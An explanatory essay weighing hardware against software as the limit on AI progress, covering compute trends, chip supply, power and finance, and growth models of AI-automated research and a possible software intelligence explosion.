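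Its first famous large success came 26 years later, in 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in a contest to recognize objects in photographs. According to Blockworks' *Friday Charts*, a financial newsletter, Alex Krizhevsky trained it on two ordinary gaming chips that cost $1,000. Training took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. At about a million operations per second, a typical researcher's workstation of the mid-1980s would have needed some 15,000 years.

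In the meantime, well-informed people thought the method was a dead end. In his 1998 paper, Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose so steeply with size. He thought a more brain-like learning rule might do better. His description was fair for the computers of the time, but backpropagation later trained AlexNet, which had about 650,000 neurons. This is a real example of Gundlach and colleagues' warning that a good method can look poor on small machines.

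According to figures republished by the website Human Progress, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 21 months before deep learning took off around 2010, and roughly every six months after that. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra used 100 million times as much training compute as AlexNet had 11 years earlier. On this account, researchers had the essential software in 1986, and most of what followed was the arrival of hardware, slowly at first and then quickly.

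### What else was missing

Computers large enough to train AlexNet existed long before 2012, which is a difficulty for this account. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could have done its training operations in about four days at full speed, and Blue Gene/L could have done them in half an hour. If hardware had been the only thing missing, one of the large government laboratories could have trained AlexNet in the 1990s.

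Price explains part of the delay. Bostrom mentions a $94 million supercomputer, twice as powerful as the 1997 record holder, that the US government had ordered for nuclear-weapons work. Krizhevsky's two gaming chips had about the same peak speed, at lower precision, and cost about a hundred-thousandth as much. Nobody was going to give the weapons computer to a small, unfashionable branch of AI, and a few borrowed days aren't enough for a researcher who needs hundreds of failed attempts before one works. This supports the hardware explanation, as long as "hardware" means what researchers can afford.

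The rest of the delay had other causes. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labeled photographs from ImageNet, a collection first released in 2009 that its creators could hardly have assembled without the internet. AlexNet also used methods that did not exist or were little used in 1986. Researchers began using convolutional layers, which look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, with backpropagation in the late 1980s. A simpler rule for when an artificial neuron responds made training several times faster, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, kept the network from memorizing its examples. Someone also had to write programs to do this work efficiently on graphics chips.

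Language models needed still more new methods, including the LSTM in 1997 and the transformer in 2017. If hardware doubles every nine months, the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues started from equals almost 11 years of hardware growth, and their own lower figure of about 3,360-fold equals nearly nine. With only the methods of 1986, backpropagation would have kept improving as computers grew, but it would now be many years behind.

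Neither side is right about the whole period. From 1986 to the late 1990s, almost no one had the hardware for large networks, whatever they knew about software. From then until about 2012 the hardware existed, though at first it was extremely expensive, and researchers lacked data, methods and probably confidence. Since 2012 hardware and software have improved together, and much of the new software is useful only with very large amounts of hardware. The record so far doesn't show whether human-level AI needs only a small extension of present methods or another idea as important as the transformer. If a small extension is enough, historians may well say that the software came first and date it to 2017 or even 1986. If it takes another such idea, they will say that the hardware came first.

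There is better evidence that hardware now limits the use of AI. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the leaders of most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can buy. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce them has been growing 3.4-fold, though both figures are rough. Demand for today's models is also weak evidence of what is holding back better ones.

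### From one training run to millions of copies

The gap between training and running also determines what happens on the day that training ends. Training a language model takes about 6ND FLOP, and running it takes about 2N per token, so training uses as much computation as processing 3D tokens in normal use. If training took T seconds and one copy handles v tokens per second, then the training cluster could afterward run

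copies = 3D/(T × v)

Model size cancels out because each copy of a larger model takes more compute to run, but training that model in the same time also requires a proportionally larger cluster.

Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If that took three months, or about 7.8 million seconds, and a copy needs 8.3 tokens per second to match a person's thinking speed, the same cluster could run

3 × 1.4 × 10^12/(7.8 × 10^6 × 8.3) ≈ 65,000 copies

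Newer models train on much more text and on their own attempts at problems, so the number of copies that could run on the computation used for training has risen. Spread over three months, Grok 4's training run averages 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The same rate of computation would produce between 107 and 640 million tokens per second, equivalent to 13 to 77 million copies at human thinking speed. This estimate uses Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 because xAI has not published how much computation Grok 4 needs to run.

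The real number would be smaller, because chips are less efficient at running a model than at training it. To produce one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters contributes to many answers. Epoch AI calculated that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips needs about 870 simultaneous users, each sending 8,000 tokens, to make full use of its processors. The chips also have to reread everything a user has already sent. Epoch AI estimated that all the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens per second for 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million for 128,000-token requests. An AI agent that has worked for hours usually has a long record to reread, so the same chips can run 40 times fewer such agents than agents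 with short records.

A model that produces words as fast as a person thinks also may not do as much work as a person. Epoch AI took this into account when it estimated the number of OpenAI's digital workers in October 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips, and used about 44% of them to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on that hardware and what is known about ChatGPT's traffic. Dividing by the 240,000 tokens that a person thinks in a working day gives 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, which gives only 2.4 to 24 million workers. The published median of 7 million combines the two methods.

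Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a newer estimate for the whole industry from projected shipments through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need this fast memory, and its supply limits how many can be made. The chips built over two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper models. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. Li and Bye expect that such a population of agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers do today.

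All this makes it unlikely that an AI that learns the way current models do would be the slow mind of the original argument. The cluster that trained Grok 4 could run only one copy at human speed if that copy needed 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 64,000 times the 10^15 that Carlsmith considered probably sufficient to match the brain. An AI might need a lot of computing power for each answer if it reached human level only through very long reasoning or thousands of parallel attempts. If matching a person took 1,000 attempts at every step, 13 million copies would shrink to 13,000, which would still be a hardware overhang, though a much smaller one.

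The developer might also obtain more hardware than it trained on, as Shulman expected for emulations. At the end of 2025, the 3.4 million most recent Nvidia chips provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had 1.1 million of these, or about 5%. If it had rented or seized the rest, its hardware would have grown almost 20-fold, as much as in three years at the current pace.

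### How fast hardware is growing

If the claim is right, capability will grow as fast as people add hardware, after any initial jump. There are several measures of that rate, and they count different things.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year, but performance per dollar of hardware grew only about 26%. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounted for about three-quarters of the growth in performance.

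Josh You of Epoch AI (2026) reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter across the industry has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, which had not yet entered the sales figures.

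Sales add to the total stock. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, which seems to be happening. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, and it grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. Chips also take time to install, so computing power in use lags behind computing power sold.

Counting operations may understate growth in the number of AI copies that hardware can run. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li combined sales figures with a measure of how well each chip runs AI agents. He found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have much faster memory, which is what long-running agents need most. At that rate, the number of agents the hardware can support doubles in about five and a half months. That pace can't last,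 because once memory is fast enough for the processors, making it faster adds little.

Epoch AI's data on prices make it possible to separate spending from better chips. Adding up its quarterly figures gives the following totals, in constant 2025 dollars:

| Year | Spending on AI chips | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
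| 2023 | $39 billion | | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

In 2024 almost all of the growth in computing power sold came from larger budgets. In 2025 more than half came from more computing power per dollar, as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. These gains arrive in spurts, so a trend based on either year alone would be badly misleading. From 2023 to 2025, computing power per dollar improved by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. If that continues and total computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year.

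Chips do more computation per dollar because their speed has risen faster than their price. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as its P100 of 2016 but did about 100 times as much computation, or 17 times as much per dollar. The longer trend is slower, with performance per dollar doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. Part of the gain in speed came from shortening the numbers used in calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Halving their length roughly doubles the speed, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to shorten them further.

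### Power, factories and money

Electricity is the most visible limit. xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households use. If cost and power kept doubling every year, the leading system of March 2030 would cost about $220 billion and need almost 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. So far, the largest sites have not fallen behind that pace. The Indiana data center already has about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI finds that the largest single site's computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

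The total power demand of AI data centers matters more than that of the largest site. Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year needs about 1.8 times as much electricity each year. AI data centers had a capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025. If the figure was 30, five more years of such growth would bring it to about 550 gigawatts, more than the United States uses on average today. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, because of cooling and other equipment. More efficient cooling could provide a one-time reduction in that overhead.

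Chip factories are a narrower bottleneck. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features on the chips. Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers expands. Epoch AI considered memory perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, when a Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" of a 25-year career. When supply can't keep up, extra spending mostly raises prices, as it did in 2025 for makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who buy memory from the same companies.

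The supply of some AI chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's own AI chips rose about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were also faster.

It is less clear whether the money will last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to fund further growth. Blockworks reported that Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it took in during the second quarter, its first such shortfall since going public in 2004, and that its shares fell 7% that week. But Epoch AI argued in an August 2026 article, based on Anthropic's expansion,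 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

A leading developer can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its computing power. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI points out that the top laboratories do not use most of the world's AI computing power, so they have room to keep increasing their share. But a company that starts with 5% of the total and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would have all of it in a little over six years, so its growth has to fall to the industry's rate before then.

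The industry's growth rate is also limited, because spending on chips can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. If that spending grew 1.7-fold a year from the $196 billion of 2025, it would reach about $2.8 trillion in 2030 and $40 trillion in 2035, roughly a third of the world's current annual output, not counting buildings or electricity. Income from AI could support several more years of growth, and a successful human-level AI would presumably attract a great deal of money. Once spending grew no faster than the economy, the doubling time would depend mainly on how fast chips improved. It would be 1.7 years on the recent trend or 2.5 years on the longer one. A mind that ran at a hundredth of human speed would then need 11 to 17 years to reach human speed, instead of five.

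## Growth models in which software keeps improving

The slow mind would take 11 to 17 years to reach human speed if nobody improved its software in the meantime. But in recent years people have improved AI software about as fast as they have added hardware, and the two gains multiply.

If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold.

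The threefold figure is only a round number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.55-fold a year, almost exactly the growth rate of hardware. With both improving, effective compute grows about 6.4-fold a year and doubles every four and a half months instead of every nine.

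A mind that runs at a hundredth of human speed would reach full speed in about two and a half years at that rate, instead of five. If budgets stopped growing and only performance per dollar improved, reaching full speed would take about three and a half years instead of more than 11. Both of the shorter times assume that models become cheaper to run as quickly as they become cheaper to train.

The 700-fold figure may be too low for today's leading models, because GPT-2 was small and Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms save much more compute on large machines. The figure also leaves out improvements made after the main training run. At Whitfill and colleagues' very uncertain estimate of 3.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow almost ninefold a year.

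If software improves at a steady exponential rate alongside hardware, progress is faster but still exponential, because the product of two exponentials is an exponential. This can change if AI starts to do the software research, because better software then speeds up the search for better software.

### Letting AI do the research

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) is the usual starting point for models in which AI speeds up its own development. In Davidson's model, the effective compute used to train an AI determines what share of tasks it can do. As that share grows, AI contributes more to research on both software and chips, and it also makes the economy richer, which pays for more hardware. Hardware therefore keeps growing, and may grow faster because of AI.

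The model includes partial automation, which matters because research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace each other. As in Amdahl's law, the tasks left to people limit how much research as a whole can speed up. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of software progress for this reason. Efficiency gains let the same hardware do more of the work that AI can already do, but on their own they would leave the human share as a bottleneck. Capability gains reduce the share of work that only people can do.

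Two later papers from the research organization Forethought start from the point where AI can do all of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask whether progress could keep accelerating after that on a fixed stock of hardware. They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, a compromise between eight months for training and a little under four for the cost of running them. The rate varies widely in other fields. Efficiency in image recognition doubled about every 16 months, and almost half of the general families of algorithms in one survey had barely improved on large problems.

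Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, turned the argument into a simulation. With A for the level of software, L for the labor that goes into research and C for the computing power available for experiments, their equations are

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · R^λ

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

L ∝ A

R is the total research effort, and α is the weight of labor in it. As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The last line creates a feedback loop, because AI now supplies the labor and better software increases that supply.

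The exponent λ sets the penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. Making researchers faster avoids much of this penalty. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AIs that think 30 times as fast. If the 0.7 exponent applies only to the number of copies, the 30 copies count as about 11, and the group is equivalent to one person thinking about 320 times as fast, compared with 900 times if there were no penalty.

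Suppose that software doubles while C stays fixed. Labor also doubles, which multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^(λα). But the next doubling is 2^β times as hard, so it takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last one. Davidson and Houlden summarize the contest between these two effects in one number:

r = λα/β

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down.

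The next table shows how much this matters. It assumes that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast at first, so a six-month doubling takes about three weeks. It also sets λα at 0.3 for illustration and ignores any limit on how good software can get.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | takes 37% longer | 44 months |
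| 1 | takes the same time | 7.5 months |
| 1.2 | takes 3% less time | 6.4 months |
| 3.6 | takes 14% less time | 4.2 months |

At the old pace, a thousandfold improvement would take five years, so the initial speed-up saves far more time than the later acceleration does, unless r is well below 1. Even if r were 0.4, software would improve about 32-fold in the first eight months before the slowdown became severe.

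### The results and their inputs

Davidson and Houlden drew their inputs at random from wide ranges:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times |
| r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | |

They guess that an AI that took 10^28 FLOP to train would gain about four of those orders of magnitude by learning as efficiently as people do. This fits Carlsmith's figure for the brain, since 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The rest would have to come from learning more efficiently than people, for which there is little evidence. In the simulation, r falls with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

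They estimate about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year or less, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would. A year of progress here includes gains from hardware, which they credit with half of recent progress. Because the model holds hardware fixed, software must make six years' worth of its usual gains to count as three years of progress. This assumption makes the forecast conservative, since companies would presumably keep buying chips. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures.

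Training time is one obstacle. If software doubles every three weeks but a training run takes three months, each new model will be several doublings out of date when it is finished. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs. After a 32-fold gain, they could repeat a three-month run in about three days on the same hardware, although the new model would be no better than the old one. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of the growth model in which some progress goes into faster training, and their main conclusions held.

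### Whether experiments tie research to hardware

The more serious objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing takes hardware. A million brilliant AIs sharing one small computer for experiments might spend most of their time waiting for it. On this view, once research is automated, chips limit software progress instead of people, so progress again depends on how fast companies can add computing power.

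The answer depends on how well research labor can replace computing power. A bakery with one oven can't bake much more bread by hiring more bakers, so bakers and ovens are complements. Research labor would substitute for computing power if clever researchers could run far fewer experiments by choosing them carefully, or could learn as much from small experiments as from large ones.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, companies use about σ% more computing power per worker. A value above 1 means that the two are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. The equations above set σ to exactly 1. If labor and computing power start out equally important and computing power stays fixed, research effort grows as follows:

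| σ | Ten times the labor | A thousand times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

At 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double research effort, so the feedback soon stops.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got two incompatible answers. Comparing labor with raw computing power gave 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Comparing labor with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its best model gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labor can't replace such experiments at all.

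Both estimates come from the same 27 observations. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending toward it, as they would if the two were substitutes. But the leading models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at nearly full size rose faster than wages. Companies were then spending a growing share of their money on these experiments even as their relative price rose, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

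The data can't settle which comparison is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments, which the second estimate depends on, never changed. Their staff numbers also include people who don't do research.

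They do show clearly what each answer would imply. In the notation used here, with hardware fixed and improvements getting harder to find (β above zero), software growth can accelerate without limit only if

- λ is greater than β, when σ is above 1;
- λα is greater than β, when σ equals 1, which is the same as r being above 1.

When σ is below 1, progress can't accelerate unless β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

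Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute experiments need. This is true if researchers can keep learning from experiments with a fixed goal, such as training a model as good as last year's. If useful experiments have to be about as large as the newest model, they won't need less compute, because the developer will use the same improvements to train a more capable model.

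### What past trends imply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, used past growth rates to address the dispute. If doubling researchers' speed with the same hardware more than doubled software progress, AI researchers could keep accelerating that progress by themselves.

His inputs were rough guesses. Efficiency had been growing 3.5-fold a year and hardware fourfold. Research labor had been growing 1.6-fold, after a discount for lower average quality and for the penalty on parallel work. He also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would progress 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing power a weight of 0.4 and labor 0.6. Research effort then grew

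4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3-fold a year

Efficiency grew 1.5 times as fast as that on a logarithmic scale (ln 3.5 / ln 2.3). But only labor grows in a software-only acceleration, so the ratio has to be multiplied by labor's weight of 0.6, which gives an r of about 0.9. Greenblatt accepted this correction after a reader pointed out an error in his first version.

This estimate of r is just below the threshold, but small changes in the assumptions move it a long way. If cutting computing power to a tenth would slow researchers by a factor of 3 instead of 2.5, r falls to about 0.7. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of AI labor, because developers also use it to train smarter models, r rises to about 1.8. Greenblatt put the chance that such an acceleration was feasible at roughly even, and the arithmetic gives little reason to be more confident either way.

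*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a newer estimate, using Epoch AI's index to measure capability. In its model, acceleration sustains itself only if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. The estimated gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. At that rate, the feedback is too weak to sustain an acceleration alone, though it appears to be getting stronger.

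### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, set out to track how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Claude led about a quarter of the work in August, under human supervision, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. The share had been under 1% in February. The August figure relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

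We can't tell from this share how much faster research is going. If AI did 26% of a fixed job instantly and had no effect on the rest, the job would go only 1.35 times as fast. But AI also helps with work that people lead, and new delays can appear elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, a problem the company compared to Amdahl's law.

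The best measurement of the effect on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff examined internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central estimate as about 1.9 times, with 1.3 to 3 plausible. He also notes that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

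The estimate depends heavily on how METR analyzes the test scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across methods, and 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI's index accelerated in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

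Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that this leaves out the hardware used for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing grew at the same rate as labor, labor would account for 55% of the speed-up, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The argument about incentives is sound, but the result depends on how much hardware Anthropic moved into research.

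### How much faster the researchers must be

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than it speeds up progress as a whole, because labor is only one input to research and software is only one input to capability. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's result. For capability to advance twice as fast because of software alone, software progress must be two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, researchers must then work four to nine times as fast. Several months of faster progress have also used up some of the easier discoveries, so she guesses that researchers now work about ten times as fast, which is not the same as having ten times as many of them.

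Others get different answers from similar models. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. He thinks the factor of about 40 implied by Anthropic's own estimate is far too high. A larger factor means that research depends more on hardware.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, started from a report that Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code per day as before 2025. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else, they would be about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight). He lowered this to about 2.5 because some of the new code is probably wordy or barely useful. Even at 2.8, under Greenblatt's exponents, research would go only about 1.8 times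 as fast. This is lower than Cotra's factor of ten partly because of timing, as Kwa used data from the spring, and partly because he counted only coding.

Kwa also considers a case in which research computing grows eightfold in two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Research would go 5.1 times as fast, with labor contributing a factor of 2.0 and hardware a factor of 2.55. Even with heavy use of AI, slightly more than half of the acceleration would come from additional chips.

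### When growth follows hardware again

Davidson and Houlden kept hardware fixed, but their equations also show what happens if it grows. The number of AI researchers is then proportional to efficiency times hardware, as in Shulman's 2008 argument, and new hardware both runs more of them and gives them more experiments. As long as r is below 1, the growth rate of software settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of hardware:

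growth of A = (λ/β)/(1 − r) × growth of C

Effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. If hardware doubles every nine months, different assumptions give these results in the long run:

| Assumption | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|
| Software has reached its limits | 9 months |
| Research needs nearly full-size experiments, and labor can't replace them | slows toward 9 months |
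| Research needs computing power of any kind, labor can't replace it, and λ/β = 0.95 | 4.6 months |
| σ = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.4 | 3.9 months |
| σ = 1, α = 0.5 and r = 0.8 | 1 month |
| σ = 1 and r above 1 | keeps getting shorter until software nears its limits |

In the rows with a fixed doubling time, progress tracks hardware growth, as it did in Whitfill and colleagues' model, even where progress is much faster. In these cases, the original claim is right that progress depends on hardware but wrong about the doubling time.

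The case with full-size experiments comes closest to the original claim without assuming that software is finished. If research computing and the size of the leading models grow together, the number of full-size experiments a company can run stays the same. Research effort then stops growing while discoveries get harder, so software adds less each year. That slowdown is difficult to reconcile with the past decade, when efficiency kept growing at about 2.5-fold a year. The growing number of researchers could have made up the difference, but only if labor can substitute for computing.

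If r is above 1, hardware matters little during the acceleration but determines the growth rate again when it ends. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, software would have improved a millionfold by then, as much as hardware would improve in 15 years if it doubled every nine months.
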